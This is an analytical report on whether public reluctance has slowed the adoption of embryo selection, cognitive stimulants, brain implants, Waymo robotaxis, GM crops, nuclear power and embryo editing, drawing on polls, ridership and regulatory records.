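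Advertised figures can make the benefit of embryo selection look larger than it is. The model used by Nucleus projects a 14.3-point difference in IQ among ten embryos, according to Radar Digital's *Nucleus Genomics offers embryo selection by estimated IQ*. If that is the difference between the highest and lowest embryos, choosing the highest would gain only about seven points over the average embryo, which is what parents could expect without selection.

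Eurofertile reports that the American Society for Reproductive Medicine and the American College of Medical Genetics consider polygenic screening unready for clinical use. Scientific American's *The Myth of the Designer Baby* reports that no country includes polygenic risk scores in standard care, and that the scores come mostly from research on people of western European ancestry and may not work for others. These criticisms are about accuracy, so they do not count as reluctance, although some of the doctors who make them may also have moral objections.

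American law lets parents and clinics decide whether to select embryos for intelligence. In September 2026 the National Advertising Division, an industry body that reviews advertisements, recommended that Nucleus change its advertising, according to Simplify's *Nucleus Genomics*. The division's recommendations are not legally binding. Britain allows clinics to test embryos only for serious medical conditions, and Germany has similar limits. Couples there who wanted to select for intelligence would have to get around the rules or travel abroad.

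### The effect on the average newborn

The average IQ gain across a whole generation equals the share of births that come from IVF, times the share of IVF parents who select, times the average gain per selected child. About 2.6% of American births come from IVF. For the share of parents who select, this estimate uses the 38% of respondents who told Meyer and colleagues that they were more than 50% likely to use screening. Many patients have far fewer than ten usable embryos, and a realistic gain for a couple with about three is three points. The average newborn then gains 0.026 × 0.38 × 3 ≈ 0.03 IQ points.

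| IVF share of births | IVF parents who select | Gain per selected child | Gain for the average newborn |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2.6% | 38% | 3 points | 0.03 points |
| 2.6% | 100% | 3 points | 0.08 points |
| 2.6% | 38% | 6 points | 0.06 points |
| 2.6% | 100% | 6 points | 0.16 points |
| 2.6% | 100% | 11.5 points | 0.30 points |
| 10% | 100% | 6 points | 0.60 points |

Average IQ scores rose by about three points per decade for much of the twentieth century, according to *SRG 4*. A gain of 0.08 points equals about three months of that rise. The gain would be 2.6 times as large if every IVF patient chose to select, and 38 times as large if every child were conceived through IVF. The need for IVF therefore limits the gain across the population far more than the reluctance of IVF patients does. Most couples can conceive without IVF and have good practical reasons to avoid it, even if they don't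 object to selection.

A small rise in average IQ can have a proportionally larger effect on the number of very able people, which matters for forecasting scientific discovery. About 0.13% of people have an IQ above 145, and raising a group's average by three points would nearly double that share. If all IVF parents selected embryos for intelligence, a three-point gain would increase the number of people above 145 in that generation by a little over 2%, and a six-point gain would increase it by about 6%. If 38% of IVF parents selected, a three-point gain would increase it by under 1%.

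Any such effect would also take decades to reach the workplace. Suppose every American IVF patient selected embryos from 2027 onwards and each resulting child gained three points. The first of these children would turn 25 in 2052. By 2062, people born in 2027 or later would make up about a quarter of workers aged 25 to 64, and the average worker would have gained 0.02 points.

The weakness of the product limits the adoption of embryo selection more than people's reluctance does. The comparison with the SAT course suggests that companies could lose more than a third of their potential customers among IVF patients to reluctance. A cheaper and more accurate test would persuade some people who now refuse for practical reasons. Even then, the effect on the population would stay small until IVF became easy enough for fertile couples to choose it, or iterated selection became possible.

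### Stimulants

Most American adults take caffeine every day, so people have no general objection to using a drug to stay alert. Prescription stimulants are more controversial. Doctors prescribe methylphenidate (Ritalin) and amphetamine for attention deficit hyperactivity disorder, and modafinil for narcolepsy. Some healthy people take these drugs to study or work longer, often illegally, without a prescription.

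*Prevalence and Correlates of Prescription Stimulant Use* (Compton, Han and colleagues, 2018) estimated that about 2% of American adults misused prescription stimulants in a given year, most commonly to be alert or concentrate. Use is higher in some professions. In an informal 2008 poll of 1,400 readers of the journal *Nature*, one in five said they had taken such drugs for non-medical reasons to improve focus, concentration or memory. People who had tried the drugs were probably more likely to answer, so the true share among scientists may have been lower.

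The measured benefit of stimulants is small. Roberts, Jones and colleagues (2020), in *How effective are pharmaceuticals for cognitive enhancement in healthy adults?*, pooled experiments that tested people after a dose. Methylphenidate improved performance by 0.21 standard deviations and modafinil by 0.12, while amphetamine had no clear effect. On a scale like IQ's, these gains would be about three and two points. They are similar to what embryo selection offers, but they last only hours.

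Even that may overstate the benefit for difficult work. In *Not so smart?*, Bowman, Coghill and colleagues (2023) gave 40 healthy volunteers the three drugs or a placebo and asked them to choose the most valuable set of items that would fit in a bag with a weight limit. The drugs made people try harder but lowered the quality of their effort. A student who feels more productive on Ritalin may therefore overestimate how much it improves their work.

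Participants in *SRG 4* disagreed about this in 2014. One was extremely sceptical that diet or drugs could add even one or two IQ points without downsides that outweighed the gain, and was far from convinced that long-term stimulant use helps. Another answered that IQ was the wrong measure, because stimulants improve focus and conscientiousness, and a clever person who can't sit down to work may still fail. Those benefits could explain why people keep taking drugs that hardly change their test scores.

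About four-fifths of Nature's readers thought that healthy adults should be free to take these drugs. Most wanted restrictions for children under 16, yet a third said they would feel pressure to give the drugs to their own children if other children at school were taking them. A parent could support a rule against a drug and still give it to her child if the rule didn't stop other children from taking it.

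Public reluctance seems to be a minor obstacle to stimulant use. Healthy people would probably take more stimulants if they were as easy to buy as coffee, but governments restrict them, mainly because they can cause addiction and heart problems. A safe pill with a large, lasting benefit would test public attitudes better, but none exists. Bostrom thought drugs were unlikely to raise intelligence by much.

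### Brain implants

Brain implants have relieved the symptoms of Parkinson's disease, let paralysed people control robot arms and helped patients communicate when they can't speak. No company sells implants to healthy people who want to think better, so no one uses them for enhancement, regardless of public opinion.

Bostrom doubted that implants would ever make healthy people much more intelligent. According to *SRG 4*'s summary, he argued that surgery carries health risks and that eyes, ears and hands already move information in and out of the brain well. Faster input would not help much if the brain's own processing were the bottleneck. Copying knowledge directly from one brain to another looks even harder, because each brain stores concepts in its own way. A participant who had done doctoral research on brain-computer interfaces agreed with everything Bostrom wrote about them.

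Others thought he had underrated simple improvements. One wanted a mental notepad for remembering names and where the car was parked. Another said that searching the web by phone, instead of only at a desk, had helped significantly, and expected searching by thought to help further. But ordinary devices can provide much of this without surgery, and they keep improving, so an implant has to be better than the latest phone or headset.

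Medical results so far support Bostrom's point about competition. *A high-performance speech neuroprosthesis* (Willett, Kunz and colleagues, 2023) describes implanted electrodes that turned a paralysed woman's attempts to speak into text at 62 words a minute. This is a great help to someone who has lost her speech, but a healthy person would gain nothing from such a device, because ordinary conversation runs at about 160 words a minute.

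The division between treatment and enhancement is especially sharp for implants. In a November 2021 Pew Research Center survey, 77% of Americans favoured using computer chips in the brain to help paralysed people move, but 78% would not want one themselves to process information faster and more accurately. In a similar Pew survey in 2016, 66% did not want an implant to improve their concentration and thinking. Opposition did not fade as medical research advanced between the surveys, and it may have grown, although the wording changed.

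Many of these people object to the operation. In the 2021 survey, about half said that brain chips would be more acceptable if doctors could implant them without surgery. The 78% therefore includes people who would refuse any unnecessary brain surgery, along with people who would refuse the chip even if it required no surgery. Only the second group is reluctant in the strict sense, and the survey does not report its size.

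Bystanders might also object. One participant in *SRG 4* compared implants with Google Glass, the camera-equipped spectacles that gained little social acceptance. An implant that recorded whatever its owner saw would be harder to notice and to switch off. People who do not mind others improving their memory might still want to ban such a device from schools, workplaces and changing rooms. For now, the lack of a useful product is enough to explain why healthy people do not have implants, and reluctance has not yet delayed adoption.

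## Driverless cars: passengers' fears, actual ridership and local bans

Driverless taxi rides are on sale, unlike brain implants for healthy people, so analysts can compare years of polls with what passengers later did. Most of the evidence concerns Waymo, which sells nearly all the paid driverless rides in the United States.

### Polls about fear since 2016

Since 2016, the American Automobile Association (AAA) has asked American drivers whether they would be afraid to ride in a fully self-driving car.

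| Survey | Afraid | Unsure | Would trust the car |
|---|---|---|---|
| January 2016 | 75% | not given | not given |
| Early 2017 | 78% | not given | not given |
| Late 2017 | 63% | not given | not given |
| April 2018 | 73% | not given | not given |
| January 2019 | 71% | not given | not given |
| January 2020 | 60% | 28% | 12% |
| 2021 | 54% | 32% | 14% |
| 2022 | 55% | 30% | 15% |
| January 2023 | 68% | 23% | 9% |
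| 2024 | 66% | 25% | 9% |
| January 2025 | 61% | 26% | 13% |

AAA changed its method in 2021 and warns against comparing later results with earlier ones, according to Puma's *Fear of Self-Driving Cars on the Rise*. The fall from 60% to 54% may therefore be due to the new method. Since the change, fear has risen by seven points, although Waymo's driverless service spread from the suburbs of Phoenix to several large cities in those years.

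Fear of self-driving cars seems to follow the news. In late 2017, AAA calculated that 20 million more drivers would trust a self-driving car than a year earlier (Fortune, 2018). That gain vanished within months. Digital Trends' *Nearly 3 in 4 Americans are reportedly afraid of self-driving cars* links the reversal to deaths in Florida, California and Arizona involving vehicles that were driving themselves. The 13-point jump in fear in January 2023 is harder to explain. AAA's research director mentioned crashes in which drivers had relied too much on driver-assistance systems, which are a different product. The worst robotaxi scandal so far, at Cruise, came in October 2023, and the next survey found fear slightly lower. With fewer than 1,000 drivers in a survey, changes of two to five points could be due to chance.

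Fear doesn't always mean refusing to ride. Puma, in *Fear in Self-Driving Vehicles Persists*, reports that in January 2025, 61% of drivers were afraid of self-driving vehicles, but 53% said they would not choose to ride in a robotaxi, so at least 8% were afraid without ruling out a ride. AAA's survey also leaves out people who don't drive, some of whom need taxis most.

Much of this fear is about whether the car works, so it is not reluctance in the strict sense. Zhang, Steinbach and colleagues (2026), in *Trends in U.S. Drivers’ Perceptions and Attitudes Toward Vehicle Automation, 2019–2025*, found that malfunction was drivers' most common concern. Their comfort with robotaxis declined over the period, while comfort with fully automated trains and subways increased. People who objected to automation itself would presumably have disliked both.

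### Whether a ride changes people's minds

In Pew's February 2026 survey, 71% of adults said they would be uncomfortable in a driverless car, and 5% had ridden in one. Batur and Pendyala's *America meets the self-driving car* reports a survey of 8,567 adults in February and March 2026, in which 7% had ridden in one. Of those riders, 72% said they would be comfortable riding alone, compared with 21% of everyone else.

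All these surveys probably overstate how many people have ridden in a driverless car. According to Gizmodo, about one American in ten told Gallup in autumn 2025 that they had, which would be some 27 million adults. But according to Waymo's *Accelerating our global growth*, the company had provided only a little over 20 million rides by February 2026. Even at 1.5 people per ride, that makes 30 million passenger trips, and regular customers took many of them. Other companies' robotaxis added few trips. Some respondents must have counted something else, such as a ride in a friend's Tesla using driver assistance. Pew's figure of 5%, or about 13 million people, is more plausible but still looks high.

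Like the similar gap in Pew's survey, this 51-percentage-point difference could come from learning, self-selection or both. For self-selection alone to explain it, comfortable people would have to be about eight times as likely as others to take a ride. This estimate comes from Batur and Pendyala's figures. Of the 7% of adults who have ridden, 72% are comfortable, which is about 5% of all adults. Comfortable people make up 24.7% of adults, so about 20% of them have ridden, against under 3% of the rest.

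A ratio of eight is plausible, because other differences between riders and non-riders are nearly as large. In the same survey, 18.1% of people with graduate degrees had ridden, compared with 3.1% of those with some college education. Among people aged 25 to 44, 12.8% had ridden, compared with 1.1% of those aged 65 and over. Riders were also richer and more often male. Batur and Pendyala write that "nothing matters more than firsthand experience", but self-selection on this scale could produce the same result.

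Studies that question the same people before and after a ride can separate learning from self-selection. Liu and Xu's *Public attitude toward self-driving vehicles on public roads* (2020) found that a ride made ambivalent people more positive, which is evidence of some learning. However, participants in such a study have already agreed to get into the car, so it cannot show how a ride would affect someone who refuses. A stronger test would offer free rides to a random half of a city's residents, then compare everyone who received the offer, including those who never used it, with everyone who did not.

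Comparing places avoids some self-selection, since few people move to a city for its robotaxis. Kothari's *Americans Are Warming Up To Robotaxis* describes a survey of more than 3,000 consumers in which 52% of those living in Waymo's service areas thought robotaxis should be legal, compared with 34% elsewhere. Among parents, 30% inside the service areas and 12% outside would let their children ride. But Waymo chose to start in places with permissive rules and many technology workers, so residents there may already have been more favourable to robotaxis before the service began.

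Familiarity may also affect use and general opinion differently. The market research firm YouGov reported in *Tracking Waymo's appeal* (October 2026) that Americans' impression of Waymo had worsened during the year while their willingness to consider using it had risen. A poll of opinion alone would have been a misleading guide to sales.

Even if riding in driverless cars persuades people, it has not yet had time to change national opinion much. If riding caused the entire gap in comfort between riders and non-riders, it would have made 51% of riders comfortable. Riders are 7% of adults, so that would be fewer than four adults in a hundred.

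### Were cars or willing passengers scarce?

Waymo's paid rides rose from 50,000 a week in May 2024 to 500,000 a week in March 2026 (Oh, *Waymo’s now serving more than 500,000 paid robotaxi rides every week*). On 17 November 2026 the company still gave the figure as "over half a million" (FutureSearch, *What will Waymo or Alphabet report as the weekly paid ride figure*).

Total rides depend on the number of cars as well as on demand, so rides per car is a better test of whether reluctance slowed the growth. If Waymo were running out of willing passengers, adding cars would lower the average number of rides per car.

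| Period | Paid rides a week | Cars | Rides per car per day |
|---|---|---|---|
| April–May 2025 | 250,000 | 1,500 | 24 |
| December 2025–February 2026 | 400,000 | 3,000 | 19 |
| March–June 2026 | 500,000 | 3,871 | 18 |
| November 2026 | over 500,000 | 4,488 | at least 16 |

The fleet tripled while rides per car fell by a third at most. The last ridership figure is a minimum, because Waymo has not published a total since March. FutureSearch estimates that the true number is 550,000 to 700,000 rides a week, or 18 to 22 per car per day. The fleet counts for June and November come from safety recalls, which include cars being tested or waiting to enter service. Rides per car may also have fallen because Waymo expanded into less dense cities, where cars drive further between customers.

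Mileage is also consistent with busy cars. Driverless miles rose from about 3.9 million a week in the second quarter to 6 million by late November, much faster than the fleet grew, so the average car went from about 140 miles a day to about 190. This evidence is weaker than it looks, because the total includes miles driven without a passenger, which Hubbard found were increasing in California.

Waymo's waiting list and fares support the same conclusion. Nearly 300,000 people had joined the list by the time Waymo opened its San Francisco service to everyone in June 2024. In spring 2025, the fare-comparison app Obi found that the average Waymo ride in the city cost $20.43, compared with $15.58 for Uber and $14.44 for Lyft. Companies short of customers don't usually charge 30% more than their rivals. Some passengers evidently prefer a car without a driver, and others will pay extra for the novelty.

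A University of Southern California survey of 1,280 Los Angeles County residents, conducted between February and May 2026, found that 5% had used a driverless taxi in the previous year and 28% had used a service such as Uber or Lyft, according to MyNewsLA's *USC Survey Finds Angelenos Wary of Driverless Cars* (2026). Only 9% thought driverless cars were safe from crashes, the lowest rating for any form of transport in the survey. However, 23% rated them safe from harassment and crime, compared with 17% for Uber and Lyft. Among women the figures were 21% and 13%, so the lack of a driver may be a reason for a woman travelling alone at night to choose a driverless car.

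Suppose the only potential customers are the 28% of adults who already use ride-hailing, and a quarter of them would accept a driverless car, in line with the national polls, which puts the ceiling at 7% of adults. With the average values in the Bass model, a product with that ceiling takes almost nine years to reach 5% of the population. If all 28% were willing, it would take about 3.4 years. Los Angeles reached 5% within about 18 months of Waymo opening to the general public there in November 2024, even though the cars covered only part of the county. People may try a driverless taxi sooner because one ride is a smaller commitment than buying most of the products used to calculate the model's averages. Still, a ceiling as low as 7% looks unlikely, and there is no sign that passengers' reluctance has slowed early growth.

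That could change once cars are plentiful. Britain may be a harder market, since 73% of Britons are uneasy about driverless cars, the highest share among the eight countries in YouGov's *How do people in eight countries feel about self-driving cars*. Waymo planned to start its London service in 2026.

### Who restricted the cars, and why

People who would not ride in a driverless car still have to share the road with it. In Batur and Pendyala's survey, 24.7% of adults were comfortable riding alone in one, 24.5% driving alongside one and 22.0% walking or cycling nearby. IVF, by contrast, poses no risk to bystanders, and many women who did not approve of it in 1978 still thought married couples should be able to have it.

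Worries about jobs may also affect how people vote more than whether they ride. Researchers at the University of California San Diego analysed the answers of 4,631 Americans, 85% of whom expected driverless cars to lead to job losses, according to KPBS's *UCSD study reveals public remains skeptical about driverless vehicles*. Pew collected the answers in late 2021 (HealthDay, 2026), before most robotaxi services began. Better-educated and richer respondents were more willing to ride, but also more likely to expect harm to jobs and equality.

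| Place and date | Who acted | Main motive | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| California, October 2023 | State motor vehicle department | Safety, and trust in the company | Cruise lost its driverless permits |
| New York State, February 2026 | The governor, after an outcry | Jobs | She withdrew a plan for pilots outside New York City |
| New York City, 2026 | City politicians, taxi lobby and unions | Jobs and local control | Test permits lapsed, and no commercial service |
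| Massachusetts, 2026 | The governor's office, after union objections | Jobs | It dropped a provision legalising robotaxis |
| Minneapolis, autumn 2026 | City council (proposal) | Safety and jobs | Would put a paid monitor in every car |
| California, November 2026 | State motor vehicle department | Safety | Waymo barred from freeways |

In 2023, General Motors' robotaxi company, Cruise, was competing with Waymo in San Francisco. The city's fire and transport officials complained that robotaxis blocked emergency crews, but the city had no veto, and in August the state's utilities regulator let both companies charge for driverless rides at all hours. On 2 October a human driver hit a woman and threw her into the path of a Cruise car, which struck her, stopped, and then dragged her about 20 feet while trying to pull over. Three weeks later the state's Department of Motor Vehicles suspended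 Cruise's driverless permits. It called the cars unsafe and accused the company of misrepresenting safety information, because officials said they had not at first seen the footage of the dragging. Cruise soon stopped driverless operations nationwide. General Motors ended its funding in December 2024, citing the time and money needed to expand and the growing competition.

**New York and Massachusetts.** In 2025 New York City gave Waymo permission to test a handful of cars with a trained specialist at the wheel, but the permits later lapsed. In her January 2026 budget proposal, Governor Kathy Hochul sought to legalise commercial pilots everywhere in the state except the city, where the taxi trade is strongest, but she withdrew the plan a month later, according to Popa. Opponents in both New York and Massachusetts acted before any commercial service existed, so they were not responding to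 local crashes. They were mainly concerned about drivers' incomes, so they would still object if the cars never crashed.

**Minneapolis.** The proposed monitors could intervene in an emergency and would also provide jobs, so the council's motives are hard to separate. At about $16 an hour, roughly the city's minimum wage, having a monitor in a car for 16 hours would cost $256 a day. Spread over 20 rides, that would add almost $13 to each, a large increase on a $20 fare.

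On 5 November 2026 three Waymo cars drove into a construction zone on a freeway near San Francisco, and the next day another appeared to try to pass police vehicles that were slowing traffic. California's DMV barred the company from operating or testing driverless cars on freeways from 11 November, citing an "imminent hazard to public safety", according to KQED's *‘Hazard to Public Safety’*. Waymo said the construction-zone incidents involved no injuries or collisions, according to ABC News' *Waymo suspends all driverless taxi rides on freeways after ban in California* (2026). But similar incidents had occurred on 18 May, and a recall of nearly 4,000 cars in June had not solved the problem. The restriction will last until Waymo shows the DMV that the problem is solved.

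California's order led Waymo to stop carrying passengers on freeways everywhere it had offered such rides, which was in five of its 13 operating areas, according to Aguilar Prieto (2026), in *Waymo pauses all US freeway operations of its self-driving cars*. It was the company's second freeway halt of the year in California, notes Potter, in *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents*. Cruise's suspension had also led to a national halt. One state's safety regulator can interrupt a service nationally because the same software drives all the cars, so a fault found in one place probably exists elsewhere. New York's refusal has no such effect because it concerns taxi drivers' jobs rather than the cars' safety.

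More experience with driverless cars may not reduce the demand for local control. In Batur and Pendyala's survey, three in four respondents said communities should have a say in how AI is used in transport, and people who had ridden in a driverless car were as likely to agree as those who had not.

### How the restrictions compare with the crash record

Waymo reports that its cars had 90% fewer crashes causing serious injury over 127 million miles than human drivers would have had. The company made this comparison itself, and the result depends on its choice of human drivers on similar roads. Insurance claims also suggest that the cars are safer. In 2024, researchers from Waymo and the insurer Swiss Re examined 25.3 million driverless miles and found nine claims for property damage and two for injury, where they would have expected 78 and 26 from human drivers. Claims have the advantage that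 someone outside Waymo decided payment was due, although two of the claims were still open and Waymo employees took part in the study.

Waymo's cars have not driven enough miles to show whether they prevent deaths. American drivers are involved in about 1.25 deaths per 100 million miles, so human drivers would be expected to have between one and two over Waymo's 127 million. With so few expected deaths, a difference between Waymo and human drivers could easily be luck. Waymo's cars have been involved in fatal crashes, as Kothari notes, and federal officials opened an investigation after one struck a child near a school in Santa Monica in January 2026. The cars now drive 6 million miles a week, or 100 million about every 17 weeks, so much better evidence on deaths should be available within a few years.

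Few people seem to know or believe the injury figures. Only 6% of Americans told Gallup that roads would be safer if every vehicle were driverless, according to Gizmodo. But Gallup asked about all vehicles, and someone could trust Waymo without trusting every other manufacturer.

The crash record does not show that California's regulators overreacted. Waymo's data from 127 million miles end in September 2025, before it opened freeway rides to the public, so they contain little evidence about freeways. A car with an excellent average record can also fail repeatedly in one unusual situation. A car that doesn't recognise a closed freeway lane puts construction workers there at great risk. The DMV's order applied only to freeways, where the fault had appeared, and did not restrict city service.

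The crash record seems to have had little influence in New York and Massachusetts. If Waymo's injury figures are even roughly right, keeping its cars out leads to some injuries that they would have prevented. But crash evidence is no reassurance to a driver who expects to lose his income, and a better safety record may even strengthen his opposition, since it could mean he is replaced sooner. In Minneapolis, the evidence is relevant to only part of the case for monitors. Before putting a person in every car for safety, the council would need to show that a bored passenger with an emergency button prevents more harm than the software causes. Much of the research on human supervision of automated systems gives little reason to expect that.

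### China's record

China is a useful comparison because its taxi drivers have less power to block a service. In the summer of 2024, a taxi company in Wuhan complained that Apollo Go, the robotaxi service of the technology company Baidu, was taking drivers' livelihoods. Many people online sided with the drivers, partly because Apollo Go's subsidised fares were far below those of ordinary taxis. The service continued to grow. By the end of October 2025, Baidu reported 250,000 fully driverless rides a week, the number Waymo had reached that April.

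Chinese companies had low fares, supportive city governments and no effective union veto, but the largest of them, Baidu, was not ahead of Waymo in ridership. This suggests that American opposition to robotaxis was not the main limit on their growth up to 2025. The comparison is rough because Baidu counted its own rides, its cars and software differed from Waymo's, and Chinese officials can also stop a service, with less public explanation than a Californian regulator would have to give.

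### Dividing the delay since 2009

Google began the project that became Waymo in 2009, and in October 2020 the company opened rides with nobody at the wheel to the general public in the suburbs of Phoenix. Most of those nearly 12 years passed because the cars did not yet work well enough, not because of the law or a shortage of passengers, since Arizona had welcomed such tests for years. Part of the wait may reflect a demand that the cars be much safer than human drivers. Waymo had started a paid service with safety drivers in December 2018, nine months after an Uber test car killed a pedestrian in Arizona. If Waymo's cars could already have matched human drivers without anyone at the wheel, fear of public reaction delayed driverless rides by up to 22 months, but no one outside the company can say whether they could have.

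Driverless cars have spread slowly over the past six years mainly because of cost and production. Waymo had about 1,500 cars in spring 2025 and three times as many in November 2026, and it kept them busy. The Alphabet division that includes Waymo still loses several times its revenue. Technology also remains a limit, as the freeway incidents show. Storms forced Waymo to pause its Bay Area service for about two days in late November 2026, according to FutureSearch.

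Getting legal permission has taken less time so far. In San Francisco, Waymo could carry the public without a driver from late 2022 but could not charge them until August 2023, a delay of about nine months. Regulators postponed the final decision twice after city officials objected, which accounts for about six weeks of that delay. New York City and Massachusetts remain closed to driverless taxis, so the delay there is still growing. New York matters most because Uber, Lyft and similar services provide about 4.5 million trips a week in the city, roughly nine times Waymo's nationwide total.

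New York's ban has probably not reduced the number of driverless rides in the United States by much. While cars are scarce, Waymo can use the cars it would have run in New York to carry passengers in Dallas or Miami. The ban will reduce the national total once Waymo can build more cars than the cities that allow them can use. Passengers' reluctance has likewise caused little or no measurable delay up to 2026, because there have been more willing riders than cars. The first evidence that reluctance had begun to slow adoption would be a lasting fall in rides per car at a price no higher than Uber's.

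## Technologies that public opposition did hold back

IVF and robotaxis are familiar precedents because both found customers despite opposition. Technologies that the public kept out are easier to forget because they have few users or companies, so a forecaster who relies only on familiar cases will underestimate how often opposition succeeds. Suppose 20 technologies met strong opposition and ten of them spread within a decade. If the forecaster remembers nine that spread and three that did not, 75% of her precedents spread, compared with 50% of all 20.

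She could reduce this bias by choosing precedents from a list made before the outcomes were known, such as the technologies covered by opinion polls in 1978. That list would include both IVF and nuclear power. Choosing genetically modified food, nuclear power and embryo editing creates the reverse bias, because they are well known as cases where opposition lasted. Comparing them with technologies that spread can help explain why opposition lasts, but it can't show how often it does.

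### Genetically modified food

American farmers first planted genetically modified (GM) crops on a large scale in 1996. Most of these crops carry added genes that let them survive a weedkiller or kill the insects that eat them. GM varieties now cover more than 90% of the American land planted with maize, soya and cotton. Farmers in the European Union may grow only one GM crop, an insect-resistant maize called MON810, which the EU approved in 1998. At its peak in 2013, it covered about 1.5% of the EU's maize land.

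European shoppers were at first willing to buy GM food. In 1996 two British supermarket chains began selling purée made from GM tomatoes, clearly labelled and cheaper per gram than ordinary purée, and customers bought about 1.8 million cans by 1999. Sales fell after a scientist said on television in August 1998 that GM potatoes had harmed rats. The Royal Society later judged his study flawed, but the public had little trust in official statements about food after British ministers had wrongly reassured them about infected beef a few years earlier.

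The supermarket chain Iceland removed GM ingredients from its own-brand products in 1998, and most of its large rivals followed in 1999. Supermarkets saved little by using GM soya, so they had reason to drop it if even a few customers threatened to shop elsewhere. After they dropped it, nobody could tell from sales how many people would have bought products containing it.

The EU approved no new genetically modified crop or food between October 1998 and May 2004. In June 1999, Denmark, France, Greece, Italy and Luxembourg declared that they would block approvals until the EU had stricter rules on labelling and tracing. A World Trade Organization panel ruled in 2006 that the EU had unduly delayed approvals. Approvals had resumed by then, but almost entirely for imports.

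Many European farmers wanted genetically modified (GM) seed. In Spain, where the government allowed the GM maize MON810, it covered about 12% of maize land in 2004 and 31% in 2013. French farmers expanded their planting of it from about 5,000 hectares in 2006 to 22,000 in 2007, before their government banned the crop early in 2008. Since 2015 any EU country has been able to forbid GM cultivation without showing a risk to health or the environment, and more than half have done so.

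The EU has relaxed its rules for gene editing, which can alter a plant's own DNA without adding genes from another species. The European Parliament adopted rules in June 2026 that will treat plants as ordinary if their changes are limited and conventional breeding could have produced them, according to EUbusiness' *Euro-Parliament gives final go-ahead to new GMO techniques for plants* (2026). Plants with larger changes will still need a risk assessment, authorisation and labels, and countries may still ban their cultivation. Agreement took more than eight years, according to ISAAA's *Agri-Food Coalition in the EU Welcomes Approval of NGT Regulation* (2026), and the rules will apply only two years after they enter into force. Plants that tolerate weedkillers or produce insecticide will also remain under the strict rules, and these traits are behind most American GM planting.

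### Nuclear power

Austria is the clearest case of voters stopping nuclear power. Austria had finished building a reactor at Zwentendorf when 50.5% of voters rejected it in November 1978, and it never opened. The country had already paid for construction, so construction costs cannot explain the result. Italy had working reactors when it held a referendum in November 1987, 18 months after the Chernobyl accident. Almost 80% of votes went against laws that supported nuclear plants, according to *The "go-stop-go" of Italian civil nuclear programs* (2017), and by 1990 Italy had closed all its reactors.

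But reactors also became expensive in countries that chose to build them. The construction cost of Flamanville 3 in France quadrupled to €12,600 per kilowatt, and the cost of Olkiluoto 3 in Finland tripled over 17 years, according to *Flexible nuclear power and fluctuating renewables* (2023).

Finland's experience allows a rough comparison of the delays caused by political opposition and by construction problems. *The Political Economic Determinants of Nuclear Power* (Makarin, Qian and Wang, 2024) cites surveys in which the share of Finns with a positive view of nuclear power fell from 35% to 22% after Chernobyl. Parliament refused a fifth reactor in 1993 and approved one in 2002. The builders of that reactor, Olkiluoto 3, planned to finish in 2009, but regular production began only in 2023. Political refusal therefore delayed the reactor by at most nine years, compared with about 14 for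 construction problems.

The two causes are harder to separate in the United States, because opposition can itself raise costs. *The Subnational Political Economy of Power Plants* (Benson, 2019) compared American plants begun in the 1960s and 1970s. Nuclear plants cost more in states with stronger pro-environmental politics, but coal plants, which attracted much less protest at the time, did not. This suggests that opposition, rather than generally higher building costs in those states, made nuclear plants more expensive, but Benson had no direct measure of local opposition. The Diablo Canyon plant in California, which drew record crowds of protesters, opened about ten years later than planned.

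Engineering and management also raised the cost of nuclear plants. MIT's *Study identifies reasons for soaring nuclear plant cost overruns in the U.S.* reports that, over 50 years of American construction, later plants built to an existing design cost more than the first one, and changes in safety rules explained only some of the excess. Some of those rules were responses to real dangers, so their cost was not due to public reluctance. The Cato Institute's *Would carbon tax rejuvenate nuclear energy* gives the example of a 1975 fire at the Browns Ferry plant in Alabama.

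Makarin and colleagues put more weight on politics after Chernobyl. In the 15 democracies they studied, the yearly growth in the number of working reactors fell by 0.7 to 1.2 per country, compared with at most 0.3 elsewhere. They argue that the fossil-fuel industry took advantage of public fear. After the accident, members of the US Congress who received more money from fossil-fuel companies became more likely to vote against nuclear power, and British MPs sponsored by mining unions spoke against it more often.

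This argument has a problem with timing. Reactors take years to build, so those that opened in the late 1980s mostly came from orders placed in the 1970s. American utilities had stopped ordering reactors by 1979, according to Benson, so in the United States Chernobyl could have affected only plants already under construction, which it may have slowed, and any later revival. An earlier paper, *The Political Economic Effect of Chernobyl on Nuclear Energy Investment* (Qian, 2023), attributes the worldwide decline to longer construction delays in democracies.

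Japan built reactors more cheaply and quickly than the United States, partly because its national government paid local councils, farmers and fishermen near proposed sites, according to research that Benson reviews. Those payments did not stop national opinion from changing after the Fukushima accident in 2011. The share of Japanese people clearly opposed to nuclear power rose from between 20% and 30% to 70% within months, according to *Geospatial Dynamics of Online Attention to Nuclear Power in Japan* (2026). Fewer than a third of the country's 54 reactors had restarted by the start of 2026.

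### Editing human embryos

In November 2018 the Chinese scientist He Jiankui announced the birth of twins whose embryos he had edited to try to make them resistant to HIV. A Chinese court sentenced him to three years in prison. *Human Germline and Heritable Genome Editing* (Baylis, Darnovsky and colleagues, 2020) surveyed the policies of 106 countries. Seventy prohibited starting a pregnancy with an edited embryo, five more prohibited it with possible exceptions, and none explicitly allowed it. Many of these bans are older than the 2018 announcement. Most EU countries, for example, have ratified the Oviedo Convention, a 1997 treaty that forbids heritable editing.

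To block trials that involve edited embryos, the United States relies on a paragraph that Congress has added to the Food and Drug Administration's budget every year for about a decade. The paragraph prevents the agency from considering such trials. A House subcommittee chairman left it out in 2019, but the full committee restored it (Roll Call, *Lawmakers put funding ban on human embryo gene editing research*, 2019). The House kept the paragraph in the 2027 spending bill it passed in June 2026 (Newberger, Koblitz and colleagues, *Riders on the Storm Part 1*, 2026).

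Several companies have started work despite the ban. Undark's *Embryo Editing and the Push for Artificial Inheritance* (2026) names three that in 2025 hoped to edit embryos: Bootstrap Bio, Preventive and Manhattan Genomics. Manhattan Genomics closed in March 2026, and its co-founder Cathy Tie started Origin Genomics, which was testing its method on cells that September (Stein, 2026, *This startup wants to prove gene-editing embryos is safe*). Tie hopes to get round the federal ban through state "Right to Try" laws, which give patients access to unapproved treatments (Center for Genetics and Society, *Serial Entrepreneur and “Frankenstein’s” Ex Launches (Another) New Germline Editing Startup*).

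Embryo editing is not ready for clinical use, regardless of what the law allows. It often changes some of an embryo's cells and not others, and a clinic can test only a few cells without destroying the embryo, so nobody can be sure before a pregnancy that the edit has worked. A fertility specialist who now advises Preventive said in June 2025 that the technology was three to five years from clinical use, according to Undark. Three professional societies thought research into its risks would take much more than a decade.

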